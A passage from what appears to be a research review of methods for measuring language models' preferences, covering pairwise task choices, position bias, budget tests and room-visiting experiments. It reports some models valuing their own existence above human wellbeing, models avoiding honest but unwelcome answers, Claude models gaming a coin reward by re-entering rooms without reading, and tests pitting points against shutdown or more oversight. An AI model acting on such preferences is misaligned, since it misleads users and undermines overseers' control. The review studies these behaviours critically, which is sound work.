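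Averaging the percentages directly would have given 75 per cent, which is close, but the error grows with the bias. If a task wins 99 per cent of trials when first and 20 per cent when second, the plain average is about 60 per cent and the log odds give 83. The plain average is too low because when a model nearly always picks the first option, preferring that option can barely raise its share. However, the log-odds estimate depends heavily on the extreme figure. If the task won 95 per cent of trials when first instead of 99, the estimate would fall from 83 to 69. Measuring the preferences of a strongly biased model therefore takes many trials.

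Papers often report these scores in Elo points, a unit from chess ratings in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

The statistical model places all options on a single scale, so it cannot represent an intransitive cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Researchers have to look for cycles separately, and a cycle in a sample of choices need not mean that the underlying preferences are cyclic. Suppose A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's. A researcher who observes one choice from each pair will see a cycle about 13 per cent of the time, because the preferences are weak enough for noise to reverse some choices. Position bias can also produce cycles. If the AI system always picks the first option and the order is random, she will see one 25 per cent of the time.

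### Stated choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between possible states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt showed two of them and asked the model to answer only "A" or "B" for the one it would prefer. These are stated preferences, as the paper notes, because the model's answers had no consequences.

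Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise and lets the amount of noise differ between options. This allows for a language model that is consistent about one outcome and erratic about another. Larger language models were more decisive and produced fewer preference cycles, and the rate was below 1 per cent for the largest. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also report that some models valued their own existence above human wellbeing.

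They showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. This keeps position bias from favouring either option, but it also makes the bias look like indifference, because a model that always answers "A" splits 50:50 on every pair. Larger models could therefore appear more decisive partly because they have less position bias.

### Short and long versions of the same task

Wang and colleagues replaced the hypothetical outcomes with work that the model had to do. In their first experiment, both options were the same kind of task, but one was twice as long. Three of the six kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The pairs ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160, with shorter lists for metaphors. Each of the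 20 models made 900 choices.

A model that dislikes long answers in general would tend to choose the shorter version of every task. The researchers therefore compared how often each model chose the shorter version of tedious tasks and of creative tasks at the same output length. They used the difference to measure tedium aversion, and it was usually positive. It also rose with the models' scores on a general capability index, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that do not. More capable models without reasoning mainly chose shorter tedious tasks, while more capable reasoning models also chose longer creative ones.

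The comparison controls for length but not for the chance of making a mistake. A model can get a Roman numeral wrong, and it has twice as many chances to do so with 160 numerals as with 80, but a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. The model also had to answer without showing its working. A model that expected errors on the long list might choose the short one to give the user a correct answer, even if it didn't mind tedium. Asking the model separately how many items it expected to get right would help to distinguish a concern for accuracy from a dislike of tedium.

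Position bias could also explain part of the correlation between tedium aversion and capability. The curves fitted to these choices have no position term. A model that always picked the first list would choose the shorter one half the time for every kind of task, and so show no tedium aversion. If weaker models have more position bias, as they did in the other experiments, tedium aversion will seem to grow with capability. But the correlation was strongest among the reasoning models, which had the least position bias in those experiments.

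### Choosing which question to answer

The second experiment repeatedly offered each model two questions from different categories. Nine categories each held 20 real questions from Quora, including requests for explanations, troubleshooting help, relationship advice, recommendations and ethical judgements. The tenth held 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, the researchers let models write about anything they wanted, then had a language model invent a casual question that each text might answer. For example, an essay on fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special. Each model made 900 choices and answered the question it picked each time.

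Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explanations and troubleshooting came next, while recommendations and ethical judgements scored well below average in all 20 models. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the top one over the bottom one about 97 per cent of the time.

The leisure result is less clear than its size suggests, because a language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others. The models may favour questions that read like their own text, whatever the subject. The leisure questions also tend to be abstract, with no wrong answer and little risk of offending anyone. Testing machine-written questions about practical subjects, such as broken printers and tax forms, would show how much of the lead comes from the writing. The result shows that models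 tend to choose questions whose answers resemble what they write when given no topic. Calling this a preference for leisure suggests that they treat the other questions as work, which the choices can't show.

The researchers then looked for features that predicted the choices. They had the 20 models label each of 514 questions on 15 features, such as how likely an honest answer was to be unwelcome. The table gives the pooled effect of four features with the others held constant. The last column converts each effect into the share of choices in which the models would pick a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one without it.

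| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer is likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy. They argue that older models flattered their users, whereas these models avoid saying anything when an honest answer would be unflattering. The avoidance is large and appears in all 20 models, but the experiment does not show that the models are trying to please users. A model may instead expect an argument, or be unsure how to phrase the answer. The models could also always choose another question. In an ordinary conversation, a model usually has only the question the user asked, and its tendency to choose a different one when it can doesn't show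 whether it would answer the user's question honestly.

The labels are a further weakness. The main analysis compared each model's choices with its own labels, so something else about a question could lead a model both to label it as an uncomfortable truth and to avoid it. Labelling was also fairly inconsistent between models, with an average agreement of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the majority label for each question gave the same overall pattern, but the effects for individual models changed considerably, most of all for obscenity and unwelcome truths. The researchers take this as evidence that a model avoids what it considers uncomfortable even when other models disagree, but a shared cause of the model's labels and choices would produce the same result. The obscenity figure needs particular caution because 94 per cent of the labels on that feature were "none",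 so it depends on few questions.

### Occupational tasks and agreement between models

The third experiment used GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks that OpenAI published. Wang and colleagues took 20 tasks from each of nine sectors of the economy and gave every model 720 pairs. Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest. Real estate, retail, and finance and insurance ranked low, while manufacturing and health care were near the middle.

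The models agreed more about questions than about work tasks. Across pairs of models, the median rank correlation was 0.79 for the ten question categories and 0.53 for the nine sectors. It was lower for individual items, at 0.63 for questions and 0.46 for work tasks. Some pairs of models had almost unrelated rankings of the sectors. Models tended to agree with others of similar strength.

Agreement among 20 models is also weaker evidence than agreement among 20 unrelated subjects, because developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, and models from the same company may share much more. The high correlation for question categories makes it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of one model's training, but it doesn't show which part of the models' shared training produced it.

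The way the researchers paired questions also limits the rankings of individual questions. They compared the first question in each category only with the first questions in the other categories, the second only with the second, and so on. The 200 questions therefore form 20 separate groups with no comparisons between them. This is enough to rank the categories, because every category appears in every group, but not to tell whether a question in one group would beat a question in another.

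Anthropic runs similar tests on its Claude models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Task Preferences*, which summarises this part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes pairwise choices over 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models tested, the strongest predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was judged to be. Mythos Preview's choices had a higher correlation with difficulty than any other model's. It was also the first model whose choices had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning it favoured complex tasks with room for autonomous exploration.

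The results for helpfulness and harmlessness match the effects in the table above, although the two groups used different tasks and methods. The preference for difficult tasks is consistent with an aversion to tedium, since sorting 160 words is long but not hard. But these are correlations, and difficult tasks may also be more interesting or more technical. A researcher would have to vary difficulty within one kind of task to show that difficulty itself attracts the model.

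### Free time

Wang and colleagues also observed the models without asking them to choose between two options. In one setting, each model wrote 20 essays on any topic and in any style. A language model labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative and 19 as whimsical, the next most common label. The most common themes were memory, with 38 essays, and attention, with 28.

In the other setting, the researchers told each model that it had some free time and gave it a computer with web access for up to ten turns. The models differed much more in this setting. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models tended to use the tools more (r = 0.65) and cover more topics within a session (r = 0.56).

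These sessions show what a model does by default, not what it would pick over a named alternative. A model that writes about memory may never have generated the idea of a poem about football. The invitation to write about anything may itself prompt the kind of text that people write in response to such invitations. The link between activity and capability also has a simple explanation, because some of the weaker models became confused by the tools and quit early. A model that cannot get a program to run will be less active whatever it prefers.

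The sessions are more useful for generating predictions that choice experiments can test. If Opus 4.6 tends to draw fractals when left alone, a researcher can have it choose between drawing a fractal and another programming task of similar length, and see whether it still favors the fractal. The leisure questions apply the same idea to the essays.

### Capability, cycles and position

Wang and colleagues report that preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable. They measure coherence by how rarely three choices form a cycle. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67.

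Position bias complicates this result because the researchers counted cycles in the raw choices without correcting for order. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever occupational task came first by 964 Elo points, or odds of 257 to 1. On these tasks, the bias averaged 417 points in models that did not reason before answering and 101 in those that did or could. An estimate of the bias from one experiment can't be used to correct another, because a model's bias can change with the task. Mistral Large leaned towards the second option on the questions but strongly towards the first on the occupational tasks.

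The researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was 200 points or more. For questions, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60. For occupational tasks, it weakened to −0.25 (p = 0.42). With only 13 models left, the true correlation for occupational tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the filtered data provide little evidence of a relationship but don't rule one out.

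Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the occupational result may be inflated but consider the unfiltered figures more representative. They argue that cyclical choices are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or inconsistent values. This is a good argument about how the model will behave, since a trader who controls the order of the options could exploit either kind of cycle. But it doesn't answer whether more capable models have more consistent preferences between kinds of task, because a model that always picks the first task may have consistent preferences that this test can't detect.

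Even after filtering, weak but consistent preferences can produce cycles by chance, because each pair gave only one choice. After removing the effect of position, the researchers found that preferences grew stronger with capability on both sets of tasks, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.55. Stronger preferences alone would reduce the number of cycles, so the increase in coherence may be the same finding as the increase in strength, measured another way. To separate them, a researcher could repeat each pair many times in both orders and check for cycles in the majority choices.

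### Where the preferences come from and whether the choice has a stake

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. They point out that companies want models that will do tedious work, and that nobody has an obvious reason to train a dislike of real estate. However, training can have unintended effects. People complain about dull work in much of the text that models learn from, and a model could have picked up tedium aversion there.

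Comparing the assistant with its base model, which has learned from text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, would help answer this. If the base model already favours short tedious tasks, the preference probably comes from the text; if only the assistant does, later training is the more likely source. The researchers say they could not test this because they lacked access to base models. Some open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have public base versions, which would allow at least a partial test.

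A model that recognized the experiments as tests might choose creative tasks because it expects an evaluator to approve of a curious assistant. Expected approval is more likely to explain why models avoid obscene or harmful questions than how they rank occupations, because training gives models clear signals about such questions.

The claim that these choices are revealed preferences depends on whether having to do the task gives the model a real stake in its answer. A stake makes a person's answer more informative because the person anticipates the consequence and cares about it. The same can be true of a model only if its choice depends on what it will have to do next. The nine models that do not reason first produce the letter before any other text, so they would have to take the coming work into account while computing that one token. The occupational prompt makes the stake even less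 clear. It told the model that it would be assigned one of two tasks and asked which it would prefer, and only the last line told it to begin the chosen task. The researchers cut these answers off at 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this, so it should not have affected their choices.

One could test whether the stake matters by giving a model the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the task it picks. If the model avoided tedium more strongly when it had to sort the words, its choices would depend on the work that follows. If its choices stayed the same, the stake would add nothing to the measurement. The choices would still be good evidence of a disposition, since the model does the task it picked, but there would be little reason to compare them with the choices people make for real money.

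### Personas and counterparts

A prompt that gives a model a different character can completely change how the model ranks tasks. Gilg and colleagues had models play one of seven personas and choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The evil persona's ranking was nearly unrelated to the default assistant's. The correlation between them was −0.15, so one ranking would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. If the persona had reversed the assistant's ranking, the correlation would have been −1.

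Wang and colleagues did not assign a persona in their prompts, so their rankings describe the default assistant. The same model may show different preferences when a company deploys it as a gruff mechanic or a children's tutor. Researchers can easily check this by repeating the choices with the company's own prompt.

A model's choices can also depend on who else is involved, as the trust games in *Social Priors* show. In these games, the model starts with 10 dollars and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples before the other player receives it, and that player may return some of the money.

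The researchers trained some copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents in which users of AI assistants mostly wanted to help others, and other copies on documents in which the users mostly wanted to exploit others. The researchers then showed the models a record of ten past exchanges in which the other player had been generous. The models trained on documents about exploitative users sent about $7.30 if the prompt described that player as a person, but $3.70 if it described the player as a user of AI assistants. The models trained on documents about helpful users sent about $8.60 in both cases.

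When asked how much an AI-assistant user with this record would return from the full 10 dollars, both groups of models estimated about 15. The hostile training therefore did not change the models' choices simply by making them expect less. This suggests that the two groups differ in how they value dealing with such users, although the estimates came from a separate prompt and may not be the beliefs the models acted on.

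The models also distinguished between people and chance. After a record of ten exploitative exchanges, those with hostile training sent $0.08 when a person would decide how much to return and $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide. The other participant kept the remaining money in both cases, so reluctance to give money away can't explain the difference. A researcher who only tested cases where a person decided could easily mistake this distrust for a general unwillingness to share.

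### Choices between financial assets

Tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which feature a model responds to. Financial choices avoid much of this problem because a researcher can describe each option with two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the twelve models chose between portfolios described by their expected return, μ, and standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the return varies. The models answered with a single letter and held no actual portfolio, so their choices are stated preferences.

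Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here β measures risk aversion and is separate from the Bradley-Terry scores. An agent with a β of 0 cares only about expected return, and one with a higher β gives up more expected return to avoid risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

The difference is large enough to change decisions. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30, and another has 15 and 45. A model favours the second portfolio if its β is below 0.004 and the first if it is above. The fitted values imply that Qwen3 8B would pick the riskier portfolio about 59 per cent of the time and Ministral about 29 per cent. A person who delegates an investment to one of these models without stating a view on risk may therefore get a different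 portfolio depending on the model.

To measure position bias, the researchers offered each model two identical portfolios. The least biased model, Llama 3.1 8B, split its choices about 58:42 on average. Several others, including Gemma 4 and GPT-4o, almost always chose the same label. As Buchanan and Foster say, the bias has no economic consequence here, because either choice gives the same portfolio. But it can decide the outcome when two options differ and the model values them almost equally.

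They removed the bias from the other comparisons by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log odds, as in the worked example above. Cycles were then rare. At least 95 per cent of the testable triplets were consistent in eleven of the twelve models, and 86 per cent were in the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku. This supports the suspicion that position bias and noise cause many of the cycles in raw choices, though cycles may also have been rare because ranking portfolios on two numbers is much easier than ranking jobs.

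The method also recovered preferences that the researchers had trained into a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045, then estimated 0.00456 from portfolio pairs it had not seen in training. The test was favourable because training and estimation used the same formula for value. It shows that the method works when the formula is right, but not how large the error would be for a model that weighs risk differently.

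### Shopping agents

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic economic choice. Their agents visited a simulated online shop, looked at two products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and varied the ratings, the prices and short messages such as a claim that the product was a best seller.

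With the original ratings and prices, 13 of the 17 models were significantly more likely to choose the cheaper product. The effect became much larger for most models when the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, and largely disappeared when they made the prices equal too. The table shows how many percentage points being cheaper added to a product's chance of being chosen. In the last column, where the prices were the same, "cheaper" means the product that was originally cheaper.

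| | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 | 93.2 | −4.6 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 83.3 | −11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | −9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.4 | −6.4 | −6.3 |

Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents choose by rating first and use price only when the ratings are equal. If so, a single score that adds up the value of each feature would describe them badly. However, a random utility model with a fixed value for each feature can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a better rating is worth 4 units and a lower price 2. If two products have equal ratings, being cheaper rather than more expensive raises a product's chance of being chosen by 76 points, from 12 to 88 per cent. If the product already has the better rating, being cheaper raises its chance by only 12 points, from 88 to nearly 100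 per cent. Price has the same value in both cases, but it has less effect in the second because the product would probably be chosen anyway.

A separate test of how much the size of a difference matters gives better evidence for a simple rule. Doubling the price of one product had only a modest further effect, so the agents seem to respond mainly to which product is cheaper and much less to how much cheaper it is. A researcher who used such choices to infer an exchange rate between money and quality would get a different rate for each price gap.

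Thirty people who chose between the original pairs responded much less than the models did. A lower price raised a product's chance of being chosen by 9.4 percentage points, and a higher rating raised it by 5. Part of the difference may come from the sampling temperature of 0.1 that the researchers used for most models, because a low temperature makes choices more extreme. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since o3 and GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 1 and also responded very strongly.

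Position also affected these choices. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, and it hardly responded to ratings or price. When ratings were equal, most of the other models leaned towards the product they viewed second.

A shopping agent is also choosing for someone else. The researchers added a sentence about the user to some prompts, for example that the user had a tight budget or did not trust experts. The agents then based their choices almost entirely on this information. When the user distrusted experts, an expert's recommendation had almost no effect. An agent that picks the cheaper product when it knows nothing about the user may therefore be guessing that most people want to save money. To find out whether the agent has a preference of its own, a researcher could tell it that the user doesn't care about price and see whether it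 still tends to choose the cheaper product.

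## Dividing budgets, moving freely, paying costs and leaving

A single forced choice shows which of two tasks an AI system takes, but not how much of one it would give up to get more of the other. Researchers can study this trade-off by letting the system divide a budget, move between options, pay to reach one of them, or leave altogether. These designs provide more information than forced choices, but their results depend more on how the system understands prices, coins and rules.

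### Budgets at changing prices

Suppose an agent has money to spend on two goods, and a researcher changes the prices and records what it buys. If the agent buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, economists infer that it likes the first at least as much as the second, and call the first "revealed preferred" to it. If the second bundle would have cost less, they infer that the agent likes the first more, because it could have had the second and some money left over.

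An agent can contradict itself under this rule. In the table, each pair of numbers refers to goods 1 and 2 in that order.

| Prices | Amounts bought | Cost | Cost of the bundle bought in the other row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |

The first purchase implies that the agent prefers the bundle (2, 4) to the bundle (4, 2), and the second implies the opposite, so no fixed ranking of the bundles can explain both. The agent bought more of whichever good was more expensive.

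The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that involve a chain of purchases. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the agent could have been maximizing some well-behaved utility function, under which more of either good is always better.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how inconsistent an agent's choices are, the critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, a researcher multiplies every budget by the same factor, e, so that a bundle counts as affordable only if it costs at most e times what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the other bundle costs 8 out of 10, so the contradiction disappears at 0.8. An index of 0.8 means the agent's choices make sense if one allows it to waste up to a fifth of its budget.

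The index depends only on the worst contradictions, so an agent that makes one large mistake can score the same as an agent that makes many. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes alternatives, such as the minimum cost index, that also reflect the number of contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This can happen if one of the bundles costs exactly what the agent spent, because shrinking the budget even slightly then removes the contradiction. Researchers should therefore report how often GARP fails as well as the index.

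### Language models with a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first budget tests on a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They told it to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. It divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; payments to itself and to another person; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of 25 decisions 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

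They also changed the format in two ways. In one version, they wrote the price of a good as points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets the same. In the other, they offered 11 ready-made bundles from the budget line. The table gives the average efficiency index.

| | Risky assets | Now or later | Self or other | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
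| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, prices rewritten | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, 11 bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

GPT was more consistent than people in the original format. The test could catch careless choices, since 99.9 per cent of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP. But GPT's consistency dropped sharply in both of the other formats, and by more than people's did. A stable preference between two goods should not depend on how the prices are written, but when they were rewritten, GPT even tended to buy more for a recipient, itself or the other person, as payments to that recipient became more expensive.

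Even the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that GPT had preferences about these particular goods. When Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to its choices, the weight on the first good was between 0.50 and 0.51 for every pair, where 0.5 means that both goods count equally. The fitted functions imply that when one good cost twice as much as the other, GPT bought roughly a quarter as much of it, whether the goods were foods or payments to different people. People, by contrast, gave their own payment a weight of about 0.74.

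Treating the two goods alike and spending more on the cheaper one would produce GPT's pattern. An agent that did this would score a perfect 1 without distinguishing meat from tomatoes, because GARP tests only whether some preference could explain its choices. To find out whether the agent prefers one good to another, a researcher also has to look at which preference fits and check that it changes when the goods change.

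Later studies have extended the test to other models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave four language models 25 budget decisions in each of two domains, and all four scored significantly higher than agents that chose at random. This standard is easy to meet, because the simple rule would meet it too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses allocation budgets, among other tests, to check whether directly elicited preferences agree with those inferred from strategic games. A model's purchases may also look inconsistent because it adopts different personas at different prices, so *Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing a role for each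 batch of decisions and testing consistency within that batch.

GPT never received any meat, money or tomatoes, so its choices in these tests are stated preferences. Researchers could give the choices real consequences by having a model budget its own work. For example, they could have it divide 1,000 words of output between creative and repetitive tasks, vary how many words each kind of task requires, and then make it do the tasks it chose.

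### Four rooms of letters

Choices had consequences of this kind for the Claude models in Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, because a model that chose a letter had to answer it. The experiment also offered named alternatives, unlike the free-time sessions, in which models could do anything.

They first asked each model 300 times, in three slightly different wordings, what it would like to talk about. Another Claude model extracted keywords from the answers, and the researchers used the most common themes to write 20 letters for the preferred room. Consciousness was a frequent theme for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The researchers randomized the positions of the rooms and the order of the letters between sessions.

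Each session started with a tour, in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and described each room in a sentence or two. These descriptions stayed in its context for the rest of the session. The model then started in the hallway, and from then on it could enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait. It replied automatically to every letter it read.

Each model had ten sessions of free movement, ten with entry fees and ten with entry rewards, for 90 sessions across all models. Fees and rewards began only after the model had read four letters. In the fee sessions, it then received 200 coins and paid 20 each time it entered the preferred room, 10 for the coding or repetitive-task room and 2 for the criticism room. In the reward sessions, it started with no coins and earned 2 each time it entered the preferred room, 10 for the coding or repetitive-task room and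 20 for the criticism room. The table gives the average number of letters read per session.

| | Free movement | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, preferred room | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4, criticism | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4, all rooms | 10.7 | 16.6 | 11.1 |
| Sonnet 4, preferred room | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4, criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 4, all rooms | 17.4 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
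| Sonnet 3.7, preferred room | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 3.7, criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 3.7, all rooms | 10.2 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

(The figure of 4.4 is the average of the individual sessions. The paper prints 4.0, which does not match them.)

With free movement, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the room built from their stated interests, while Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly. With fees, Opus 4 read more letters both in total and in its preferred room, so the fall in that room's share from 42 to 36 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the fees reduced its interest. Sonnet 4 changed much more, and under the rewards both Sonnet models read more criticism than anything else.

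Tagliabue and Dung conclude that stated preferences and behaviour correlate reliably in the two newer models. They support this with shares and counts of letters rather than correlation coefficients, and they do not report how much time the models spent in each room.

### First moves and even coverage

The first room a model entered is cleaner evidence of its preference than the number of letters it read. Each session has one first move, and the model makes it before reading any of that session's letters. The coins had not yet appeared at that point, so a researcher can also combine the fee and reward sessions with the free ones. A model that picked rooms at random would have started in the preferred room in about 7 or 8 of its 30 sessions. Sonnet 4 started there in 26, Opus 4 in 23 and Sonnet 3.7 in 16.

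The figure for Sonnet 3.7 is surprising because Tagliabue and Dung found that it apparently had no favoured theme. A model choosing at random would start in the preferred room 16 or more times in only about one of every 1,200 sets of 30 sessions. One explanation is that the model did favour the topics but understood its job as covering every room. In four of its ten free sessions, it read exactly two letters in each room. When the researchers told it that the building held 80 letters, it took this as an instruction to read them all. An even allocation can therefore result from how a model understands its task, and the order in which it visits the options may show a preference that the totals don't.

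The preferred room was also the only one that offered friendly, open-ended conversation, so the model might have preferred it with almost any subject. The researchers could test this by adding a fifth room with equally friendly letters about subjects the model never mentioned, such as cheese-making or bus timetables. They could also give Sonnet 4 the letters they wrote for Sonnet 3.7. If Sonnet 4 liked those just as much, its stated interests would have little to do with the result.

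Reply length can also distort the letter counts. The sessions lasted 20 minutes for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and 10 minutes for Sonnet 3.7, and writing replies used up some of that time. If the models wrote longer replies to the letters they preferred, the counts would understate the time spent on those letters, much as counting pecks and measuring minutes produced different results for the hens. Fixing the number of moves per session would remove the effect of the model's speed, but researchers would still have to choose between counting letters and counting words.

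### What the fees and rewards measured

Models paid the fee when they entered a room and could then read every letter there for free. Reading ten preferred letters would cost 20 coins in one visit but 200 coins over ten visits. An entry fee therefore discourages switching between options but not staying with one, like the delay after each switch in Herrnstein's pigeon experiment.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that one could expect a rational agent to hardly ever choose the preferred room when it costs ten times as much, so the models' continued reading there suggests a strong preference. They treat the entry fee as the price of a letter and assume that the models paid it, though some did not. In one fee session, Opus 4 read four preferred letters and finished with 198 of its 200 coins, so it cannot have paid the 20-coin fee. It must have entered the room before the fees began, though it may have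 read some or all of the letters afterwards. The session totals combine letters read before and after the fees began, so they cannot show how much the fees changed the model's choices.

The fees also put little pressure on the models' budgets. Sonnet 4 finished with an average of 130 coins and Sonnet 3.7 with 173. Of the 28 fee sessions with a recorded final balance, only one ended at zero. The coins had no other use, so a model that spent them gave up nothing it was known to want.

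The models' misunderstandings make the results harder to interpret. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 didn't understand that one payment let it stay and keep reading. A model that wrongly believes each letter costs 20 coins will respond to that price. This is the usual problem of separating beliefs from values. A researcher could reduce it by asking the model, before it moves, what its next three letters will cost.

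Paying models to enter rooms had the opposite effect, because they could earn more by leaving and coming back. Sonnet 3.7 finished the reward sessions with an average of 1,150 coins. The best-paying room gave 20 coins per entry, so the model must have entered rooms at least 57 times per session on average, although it read fewer than 12 letters. About half of the letters it read were criticism, but nearly all of its entries must have been to the criticism room. Two of Sonnet 4's sessions also ended with around 1,000 coins. Opus 4 collected far fewer, and in one session it stopped visiting rooms, writing that it needed to resist the temptation to accumulate coins.

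Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that the models could collect coins without reading. They think the differences between the models show that the letters still mattered, because agents that cared only about coins would all have maximized them. But the models may have differed in how quickly they discovered the loophole, or in how strongly training had taught them to see it as cheating. Nobody told the models what the coins were for, so a model might have collected them because it assumed the goal was to increase its balance.

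They also defend the entry fee by noting that animal researchers often make access itself take effort, for example by making an animal push through a weighted door to reach food, and then measure how much it eats inside. This is a sensible precedent, but animal researchers can make the door heavier until the animal stops pushing, and food has an obvious value to a hungry animal. A stronger version of the experiment would give the coins a use, such as buying extra time in the building, and raise the price of each preferred letter until the model changed rooms. The price at which it switched would give an exchange rate between the letters and the extra time.

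The same paper gives a reason to be cautious about results from a single wording. On the wellbeing questionnaire, where totals can range from 42 to 294, Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when the researchers asked it to return its answer in a block of computer code. Rewording the room instructions a few times would show whether the models' movements are more stable than their questionnaire scores.

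### Points against a threatened penalty

Some researchers test the strength of a preference by seeing whether a model will give up points to avoid something unpleasant or get something pleasant. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this from animal studies in which, for example, an animal tolerates an uncomfortable temperature to get better food. They asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3, told them they would get that many points, and set the goal of getting as many as possible. They also told the models that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", and ran the test 50 times at each intensity from 1 to 10. When the prompt didn't mention pain, every model chose 3 every time.

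They then fitted a curve to each model's choices:

P(choosing 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × intensity)))

The switch point is the intensity, −β₀/β₁, at which the model is equally likely to choose 3 or give it up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and mostly avoided the pain above some intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 prioritized avoiding pain over points at every intensity. When the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided it as it grew worse but went back to choosing 3 when it became "excruciating".

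No one could verify that the models felt any pain, and the game had no consequences. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models seem to have a fairly detailed representation of how pain and pleasure motivate behaviour, which a model could learn from text about people. They do not claim that the game tests for sentience.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with outcomes that might matter more to an AI system. In five versions, choosing 3 would bring reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 would bring free time. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave 48 combinations of model and outcome. Intensities ranged from 0 to 10.

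Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 of the 48 combinations. The researchers then sorted all 48 by the size and shape of the change. They classed one as a smooth trade-off, four as a clear threshold, 17 as weak and 26 as no trade-off. From this they infer that current AI systems lack unified preferences.

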